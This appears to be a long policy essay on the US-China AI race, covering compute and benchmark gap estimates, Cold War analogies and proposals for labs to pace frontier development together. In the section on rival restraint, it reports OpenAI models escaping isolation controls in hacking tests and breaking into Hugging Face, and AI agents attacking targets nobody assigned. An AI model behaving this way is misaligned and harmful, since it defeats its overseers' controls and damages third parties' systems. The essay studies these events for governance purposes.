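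A second and third developer probably provide most of these checks, and a sixth or seventh adds much less because people can already compare rivals and work elsewhere. The case for founding a lab as a counterweight was therefore much stronger in 2015, when Google had no serious rival, than it is today.

### A second supplier or another contender

A buyer can usually get an alternative provider without adding a new competitor at the frontier. A hospital that uses Claude and installs ChatGPT as a backup gains a supplier without changing which companies are racing. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers may not even need the model's developer to stay in business. Caudron's plan for Europe takes this approach. So does the *Europe 2031* plan that he criticizes, since its data centers would run models that American companies had already trained.

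Purchases still affect the race indirectly. A large contract can keep a struggling lab at the frontier or lead investors to finance a new one. If several governments each sought a secure supply by insisting on a national champion able to match OpenAI, they would add contenders to the race, and the models above suggest that this would increase the danger to everyone. A government that only wants to keep its offices running can avoid this by buying from existing developers or paying engineers to maintain open-weight models that are good enough for the work.

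## How well claims about who is ahead hold up

People who want a government to fund a national AI champion, or to speed up its armed forces' adoption of AI, usually say that a rival is close behind and trying hard to overtake. If the rival is years behind, the leader can spend a few more months on testing and still be ahead. If the rival is close but not trying to overtake, hurrying may prompt it to start.

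Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI vary widely. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. Some of the difference arises because the estimates were made four months apart, but much of it comes from what people choose to measure.

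### Chips and data centers

Computing power is the easiest thing to measure from outside, because data centers are visible from space. The research group Epoch AI estimates their capacity from satellite images, company disclosures and data on chips. In *Huawei Horinger*, its entry on one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, researchers judged that a building was in operation partly from the blur of spinning fans on its cooling towers and the cars parked in front.

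Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put Horinger at roughly 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Such percentages go out of date quickly. By November 27, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at the equivalent of 1,475,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Horinger had the equivalent of 81,000, or 5.5% of that, even though its capacity had doubled in August. (To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, analysts divide its peak speed by that of an H100.)

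China looks much closer to the United States when all data centers are compared. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of capacity in China and 56 in the United States, so China has over 40% of the American total. But these totals aren't limited to AI data centers, and a gigawatt produces less computation with Huawei's chips, which are less efficient than Nvidia's. They also report that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their firm sells data on the subject, so it has a reason to emphasize how unreliable other estimates are, but a disagreement that large is still a reason to distrust any single figure.

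Estimates of chip production vary too. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations, arguing for keeping export controls on chips, wrote that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's. That implies a gap of more than 200 times, apparently because it compares Huawei's output before the increase with Nvidia's in 2027. Huawei can also catch up by one measure while falling further behind by another. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable high-speed memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, to narrow from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9.

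All these figures favor the United States, but they don't show who has the better model. A company with fewer chips can use them more efficiently or learn from its rivals' work, though it will have more trouble serving a billion customers or running a million copies of its model in a war.

### Test scores

Researchers score models on standard sets of tasks called benchmarks. In April 2026, Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. In July, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence, which had measured gaps of 9% in May and 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% and called it the lowest on record. A gap of 6% in June can't be a record low if the gap was 2.7% in April,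 so the figures from these sources must come from different scales and can't be combined into a trend.

A percentage gap also depends on how hard the test is. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had examined. CAISI (2026) reported these scores, among others:

| Test | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
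|---|---|---|
| **Advanced science questions** | 96% | 90% |
| **Repairing software** | 81% | 74% |
| **Abstract puzzles** | 79% | 46% |
| **Rewriting programs in another language** | 78% | 44% |
| **Hacking challenges** | 71% | 32% |

Someone can call the two countries nearly level by quoting only the science questions, or say that China does less than half as well by quoting only the hacking challenges. When CAISI combined all its tests on one scale, GPT-5.5 came out 460 points ahead. Each 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than 12 times as high.

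CAISI also measured the gap in time, by how long ago an American model had performed as well as DeepSeek V4. The gap was about eight months on CAISI's tests and about two months on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to publish. The eight-month figure deserves more trust, because CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that aren't public, which are harder for a developer to train for. CAISI is part of the US government, and so belongs to one of the two competitors, but it checked that it was running the model correctly by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores.

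Estimates over longer periods are similar. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

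Fewer months need not mean a smaller difference in ability. Suppose that the leader's score on the index rises by 14.3 points a year and its rival is seven months behind. The gap is then 8.3 points. If the leader speeds up to 25 points a year and the rival closes to within four months, the gap is still 8.3 points. Both rates are realistic. They are estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent progress by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

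### Military use and national rankings

People outside the armed forces have very little evidence of how well a military uses AI. The Chinese contract awards that Georgetown researchers examined show what the armed forces ordered, but not whether the products worked or whether soldiers use them. An army with last year's model and two years of practice might well do better than one that installed the newest model last week.

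National AI rankings are also weak evidence of who is ahead. In 2023, the London think tank Chatham House found that one widely used index gave equal weight to just ten indicators, so having a national AI strategy counted as much as the share of the population using the internet. Other indexes relied on the AI skills people listed on their LinkedIn profiles. A measure of public investment can't show whether a government spent the money well. Chatham House noted that some governments had nevertheless made rising in the rankings a policy goal.

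Some other measures, which track the spread of AI through the economy, favor China. In July 2026, Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. OpenRouter's customers often want a low price, and many large companies buy their AI elsewhere, so the ranking doesn't represent the whole market. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, suggests comparing how many strong developers each country has instead. He counts three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones, any of which might produce the next surprise.

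### Two readings of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". K3 had come first in a blind test of web design, ahead of the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In a broader ranking, it beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less.

The American Enterprise Institute's Ryan Fedasiuk also wrote that China had caught up. But an opinion piece summarized by OODA Loop argued that K3 was good but not a frontier model, and no cause for alarm. Others were in between. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the gap was six months and thought it was at least four.

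These people were looking at the same model. Its position depended on the question:

| Measure | Result for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| **Web design, in blind comparisons** | First |
| **Artificial Analysis index, weighted toward everyday coding and office tasks** | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| **Epoch Capabilities Index** | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
| **Forecast time for Chinese developers to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview** | About 9 to 11 months after its release |
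| **Simulated attack on a company network, in 32 steps** | 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |

The three estimates in months are from scaling01, who made them within days of the release and used a preliminary score for the Epoch index. They differ partly because a delay can mean either the time since the leader was at the follower's current level or the time the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The second figure is a forecast, so it can be badly wrong, and it is larger when the leader has just made a big jump, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April.

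Moonshot's own results for K3 are less impressive than they first look. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported, but it beat Anthropic's newer Fable 5 on only 12. None of the 35 covered hacking, biology or chemistry.

The network attack in the table comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes. People can cite its results as evidence of either a safe American lead or a vanishing one. When the institutes asked models to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks, the best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In the network attack, GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for hacking in June, had reached only step 11. K3 reached step 17 a month later, and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

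Comparing different measures also led to an unfair charge of complacency. In May, Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released K3, a model that rivaled Anthropic's on key benchmarks, and Axios cited this as evidence of how fast a lead can shrink. But those benchmarks didn't test the abilities Amodei was talking about, and K3 was well behind on the tests that did.

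Comparisons of released models can also understate the American lead. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview in February, six weeks before the company announced it, and American labs may hold back their strongest models for longer because hackers could misuse them. Chinese labs could also have better private models, but scaling01 thinks American labs do more safety testing before a release, which might add a month to the real gap.

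Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of training their models on millions of answers from American ones, a practice called distillation. If distillation explains much of K3's performance, Moonshot may be able to follow closely but not lead, because it can't copy a model that nobody has built yet. In that case, American labs that hurried would also give their followers better models to copy, so the gap might not grow. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributed.

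### The German bomb

A reader in 2026 can't check these estimates against what Chinese developers have in private. Historians can check such estimates for older races because the archives are open and the scientists have spoken about their work.

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Two chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only eight months earlier, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists in the world. The physicists who joined the American project had good reason to fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

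The German army concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it handed the research back to civilians. Germany spent about 8 million reichsmarks (around $2 million) on the work, roughly a thousandth of what the United States spent. Its scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team had managed in Chicago in December 1942.

American investigators found papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Manhattan Project continued. By then it employed more than 100,000 people, the war with Japan was still going on, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined because of the German threat, left at the end of the year. He seems to have been the only scientist who left because that threat had gone. Germany surrendered ten weeks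 before the first bomb test.

The scientists were wrong about Germany, but their fear was not foolish given what they knew in 1939. It is harder to defend how little changed once the evidence showed their mistake. People who justify an AI program by a rival's progress should be able to say what they would do if the rival turned out to be far behind.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and in October used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies estimated in August 1958 that the Soviets could have 10 of these missiles in 1959, 100 a year later, and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

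By September 1961, photographs from the first spy satellites had brought the estimate down to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Later accounts put the true number at about four. The United States had several dozen, so the gap was in its favor.

The estimate of 500 was the number of missiles the Soviets could build with maximum effort, but politicians treated it as a prediction of how many the Soviets would build. People can easily make the same mistake with trend lines for Chinese AI. The estimates also matched the interests of those who made them. Air Force intelligence usually gave the highest numbers, and the Air Force wanted money for its own missiles. The Army and the Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest. President Eisenhower doubted there was a gap, partly because U-2 spy planes had found so few launch sites. But the flights were secret and covered only part of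 the Soviet Union, so he couldn't use them to win the public argument.

Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no missile gap. Kennedy expanded the missile program anyway, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles. Khrushchev knew how far behind he was, and many historians think he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for it. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The false belief in a gap made a larger American force much easier to justify to Congress and the public, though it was not the only cause of the American buildup, since Eisenhower had already started the main programs.

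### The Soviet bomb

Americans made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet bomb, which came sooner than they expected. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years. The Soviets tested a bomb on August 29, 1949. A CIA memorandum issued on September 20 still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for one and mid-1953 as the most probable.

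The Soviets had built their bomb quickly partly because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given them the design of the American plutonium bomb. Groves had also underestimated Soviet industry and overestimated how long it would take to find uranium. The United States had planned much of its postwar defense around being the only country with the bomb, and had to change those plans in a hurry. In January 1950, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. The United States tested its first in November 1952, and the Soviets exploded a simpler thermonuclear device nine months later.

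The Soviet Union was a real and determined rival, and it was closer to a bomb than the experts thought. Even so, how close it was to the United States depended on the measure. In the autumn of 1949 the Soviets had shown that they could make a bomb, but the United States had well over a hundred.

### Whether race language creates the race

The United States started work on the atomic bomb because it feared Germany, and the American bomb then gave Stalin an urgent reason to build his own. Critics of race language fear something similar could happen with AI. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes governments feel insecure and makes it harder for them to discuss the dangers together.

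In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argued that military spending on AI does not amount to an arms race, but warned that fear of falling behind could lead armed forces to field systems before testing them properly. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that American claims about a Chinese race toward superintelligence might persuade China to start one.

Chatham House has a different objection, to how the language of a race affects a country's own policies. If a government thinks it must urgently gain an advantage, it may set ethical rules aside, or keep them only as far as they help it win. The language also makes it hard to ask whether winning would be good for everyone, because people who treat AI development as a race have already assumed that the race is worth running. Chatham House thinks a free press, the rule of law and economic equality might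 be better signs of a country's ability to use AI well than the size of its models.

American talk of a race could plausibly provoke China, but this is hard to prove. China reacts to American export controls as well as to speeches, and the controls alone would give it a good reason to build its own chips and models. It also has commercial reasons to develop AI that are unrelated to American policy. The strongest evidence for the critics would be a Chinese decision that officials justified by citing American talk of a race, but none of these works relies on a clear example.

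### Who gains from saying it

Axios observed in 2025 that the call to beat China came largely from within the AI industry. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that whoever wins will build "the AI rails for the world". Amodei used the rivalry to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, which would also hold back his Chinese competitors.

The AI investor and White House adviser David Sacks called K3's scores concerning and blamed American policy, including bans on new data centers and the push for federal approval of new models. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) notes that he had recommended the same hands-off approach for years, so K3 can't be what convinced him. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed that the government be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. Sacks also questioned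 motives, warning of companies that use regulation to shut out competitors.

American AI labs can benefit from opposite claims about who is ahead. Fear of China helps a lab that wants lighter rules or government contracts. But in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios pointed out that the share prices depended on frontier AI remaining scarce and lucrative. Investors would rather hear that the lead is safe. On the Chinese side, Moonshot gains customers by appearing level with Anthropic, and China Daily has an incentive to report that the gap is at a record low.

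These motives don't make the claims wrong. The head of an AI lab has seen unreleased models and knows things about them that a professor doesn't. The Air Force stood to gain from reports of a large Soviet missile force, but its warnings would have been right if that force had existed. A motive is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it, such as results from a test whose method they committed to in advance, but it can't replace that evidence.

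Some of the people who had the most to gain from warning about China underestimated it. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had not expected a Chinese model so close to the best American ones for another six months, and Elon Musk had suggested early 2027. SemiAnalysis, which tracks data centers, had written that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". A few days later, Moonshot, a company with about 300 employees, released K3, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. SemiAnalysis's forecast may still be strictly correct, since K3 fell short of Fable 5, but anyone who relied on it would have expected a much larger gap.

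Underestimating a rival can do harm even if there is no race to win. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) treats the gap between open-weight and closed models as time to prepare. Once an open-weight model can do what today's closed models do, criminals can use it without the safeguards. Open-weight models were six to 10 months behind in hacking ability through most of 2025, and four to seven months behind by July 2026. A hospital that planned its security upgrades around the older estimate could be several months late.

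## Whether rivals can slow down together

People who want to race usually assume that their rivals will not slow down. By September 2026, that assumption was in some doubt for American AI companies. According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that month that the industry should slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours. But a company can sincerely want a slower race and still refuse to slow down first, so a great deal depends on what the companies promise one another.

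Suppose three labs are considering an extra month of testing for every new model.

- With unilateral restraint, one lab does the testing whatever the others do, and may lose customers to them.
- With a conditional promise, each lab does it as long as the others do. A lab that keeps its word loses little if a rival cheats, provided it finds out quickly.
- With a common rule, all three have to do it, and somebody can punish a lab that doesn't.

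A company can also reserve the right to drop a precaution if a rival doesn't take it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about their rivals

OpenAI reserved that right in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its plan for handling AI abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping people make biological weapons. In announcing the new version, OpenAI wrote that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first

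- confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed,
- acknowledge publicly that it was making an adjustment,
- check that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

This makes some sense, because OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing dangerous help that anyone can already get from a rival's model. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause from Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute works on existential risks, and others. The main problem is that the least careful developer can lower everyone else's standards. Two companies with this clause couldn't lower each other's standards, since each would have to stay stricter than the other, but both could lower theirs to just above a third company's.

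OpenAI may have changed the clause since. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During internal tests of hacking ability, the models had escaped the controls meant to isolate them. Constantin also reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%, a lot for a company to take on when its rivals don't have to.

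Anthropic first promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI. Anthropic withdrew that promise on February 24, 2026. Semafor quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

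Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

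When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it said the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Such a promise matters only when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it might become hard to keep. Its defenders can say that withdrawing a promise in advance is more honest than breaking it in a crisis. Either way, its rivals learned that they couldn't count on Anthropic to hold back alone.

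The new policy instead contains three promises about competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could produce two years of AI progress, measured at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

- If Anthropic is about to have such a model and clearly no competitor is, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
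- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them, and delay if it has to.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay in a close race with one careless rival, which is the situation people have in mind when they say rivals will not slow down. In that case, Anthropic may go ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. If it does, it has to publish a comparison with its competitors and get approval from its board and from a separate trust that helps oversee the company. The July 2026 version still had an appendix of Anthropic's promises about competitors.

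Anthropic concedes that it often "will not have enough information to determine that the relevant scenario applies". Promises of this kind are limited by what labs can find out about one another.

### When two companies will pace themselves

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit will slow down without a government making them. In their model, each company chooses its speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and can see how far the other has got. Safety, the level of AI that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full speed. There is no risk of disaster as long as the more advanced company stays at or below that level. If it goes above, a disaster may happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits.

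Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A company that races always goes at full speed. Under pacing, two companies that are level at the safe limit advance only as fast as safety does. If one falls behind, it races to catch up, while the other chooses when to wait for it.

Suppose that a year at full speed raises a company's own profit by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both companies race, their profits grow by about 10% a year, and if both keep to the pace of safety, by about 5%. Racing therefore earns them an extra 5% a year in return for the risk of disaster. If that risk is the same at any distance above the safe level, the model gives these results:

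- When the risk is below 5% a year, both earn more by racing, and they can't sustain pacing.
- Between 5% and 10%, either strategy is stable. Both companies would prefer to pace together, but neither wants to pace if the other is going to race.
- Above 10%, pacing is stable and racing isn't. A leader that slows to the pace of safety gives up 10% of growth a year but avoids a larger risk, so it gains by slowing for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

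For a constant risk, the two thresholds are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is a company's gain from its own progress and β is its loss from its rival's progress. The middle case has the same difficulty as the stag hunt. If safety research goes faster, a company gives up less by waiting for it, so both thresholds fall. When safety research advances at four fifths of full speed, the thresholds are 2% and 4%.

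In the middle case, the leader's sacrifice can be very small. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader whose rival will race regardless earns about 1.5% less by slowing down briefly than by racing at once. A company that cares only about profit will still race at once.

Pacing doesn't preserve the lead, because the follower races until the two are level. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If they do, pacing would let a government slow down but not stay ahead. An agreement can also come too late to be worth keeping. If the leader is already far above the safe level, waiting for safety to catch up takes so long, and is so dangerous in the meantime, that the leader does better by racing on.

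#### Why hidden models make pacing harder

Companies have models that their rivals haven't seen. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay between building a model and deploying it. A company that cheats on an agreement to slow down can go at full speed throughout the delay, and it keeps the lead it has built even if its rival finds out and immediately starts racing.

In the example above, if the companies discount future profits at 15% a year, pacing is stable only up to a certain delay:

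| Yearly risk of disaster above the safe level | Longest delay at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| **5.2%** | 5 months |
| **6%** | 2 years |
| **8%** | 8 years |

With a risk below 5%, no delay is short enough, and above 10%, none is too long.

Real AI companies grow much faster than the ones in the example. If everything, including the risk, happened ten times as fast, these delays would be a tenth as long, and the first would be about two weeks. By comparison, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

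In some ways, agreement is easier in the model than in reality. The model has only two companies, both know exactly what level is safe, and safety advances at the same speed whatever they do. Real labs disagree about how dangerous their AI systems are, and have to pay for much of the safety research themselves. But the companies in the model ignore the harm a disaster would do to anyone else. If they counted some of it, they would be more willing to slow down.

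### How much one lab can do alone

Gan calculates what happens if one of three racing labs cuts the share of its computing power that it uses for research on making AI more capable. The last column below follows from Gan's formula for the contest over the prize for commercial leadership:

| Research share of the lab that slows | Rivals' share in response | Catastrophe if it slows alone | Catastrophe if all three adopt its share | Its chance of the prize |
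|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50% (no change)** | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| **10%** | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| **5%** | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| **0.06%** | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

A lab that slows down alone achieves only 27% to 30% of the reduction in the chance of catastrophe that the same limit would achieve if it applied to every lab. Even so, in the bottom row, one lab slowing down alone lowers that chance by 18 percentage points. In doing so, the lab gives up almost all of its chance of winning, which few boards or investors would accept.

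Gan's figures don't support Anthropic's claim that the world might be less safe if a careful developer paused alone, since the risk falls in every row. But the three labs in the model are equally careful, while Anthropic was considering a pause that leaves AI development to careless ones. If the lab that slowed was the least dangerous of the three, or if its safety research was protecting everyone, the benefit would be smaller and might disappear.

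At least one company says it has slowed down on its own. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards that were affecting the pace of its work. It cited the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's own models broke into someone else's computers, and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the company's threshold for critical hacking ability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this had hurt its competitive position. So rivals do sometimes slow down without a promise from anyone. But a company has good reason to pause for repairs after such a break-in, and that is very different from holding back for years.

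### Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier

Fudenberg and Koh note that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 urging the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. On September 12, Amodei published his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), where he gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI. The second was that, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

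Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he argues, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By pacing he means giving companies time to make their models safe and outsiders time to confirm it, without halting training. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
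2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Only the first step bound anyone, and it bound only Anthropic. It lets outsiders check safety but doesn't limit speed. The second step would limit speed but still wouldn't cover any Chinese developer.

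Amodei went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The law would set common rules for the companies it covered. Amodei still rejects stopping AI development altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He therefore accepts the race argument about China but rejects it for American companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

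### The White House accord and the talks with China

The accord that six American companies signed on September 29, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has four layers, as Gan describes them:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are,
- a team inside the company that makes sure the controls work,
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and
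- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary, though "morally binding" according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It sets no penalties and doesn't require the companies to publish what their auditors find. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Chinese developers and smaller American ones such as Reflection and Thinking Machines are outside the accord.

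Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

The accord doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model it doesn't slow the race at all, because each lab still gains as much by going faster, and would even if the accord became law. This conclusion may be a little too pessimistic about audits, since an auditor who finds a serious fault can embarrass a company into delaying a model, and Gan doesn't try to measure how well the audits will work. But such a delay depends on what the auditors find and whom they can tell.

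Governments have agreed on even less. In September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed it. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account was that both countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

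Nothing in these accounts binds either country or limits how fast it develops AI. A country can keep a person in charge of every weapon and still train new models as fast as its chips allow. The talks count against the claim that China will never discuss restraint, but they're poor evidence that it would accept any.

### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would move as people became more capable and more confident in the safeguards. Before passing each limit, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* adds that the first check would test how well people can monitor a model, and that OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or how to pass it.

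This proposal would limit speed as well as check safety, because a lab without adequate safeguards would have to wait. So far it binds nobody, including OpenAI, and it would cover only labs that sign up.

OpenAI wanted to measure progress partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of eight means, roughly, that the model's predictions of the next word are as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words.

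Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought the measure would push labs toward reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. A lab at its perplexity limit could use reinforcement learning to keep improving its model at hacking or research without making it any better at predicting text.

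Kaplan and OpenAI disagree about how to measure progress, but not about whether labs should limit it. The race argument doesn't lead one to expect two close competitors to publish figures for this purpose, though neither has yet promised to stop at a particular number.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors have to check different things under different rules. To enforce a limit on the size of training runs, they have to know how much computation went into each model. Under Gan's common rule, they have to know how a lab divides its chips between customers and research. Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, they have to test models before release and confirm that the lab hasn't hidden a better one.

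Large computing sites are the easiest part to monitor, because satellites can photograph them. But a data center training a forbidden model looks much like one running models for customers. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. If a chip like Nvidia's H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second, Epoch AI's capacity estimates imply that Colossus 2 could do 10^26 operations in about two days and Huawei's Horinger site in about five weeks. An inspector who only counts chips can show that a country could break a limit of that size, but not that it has.

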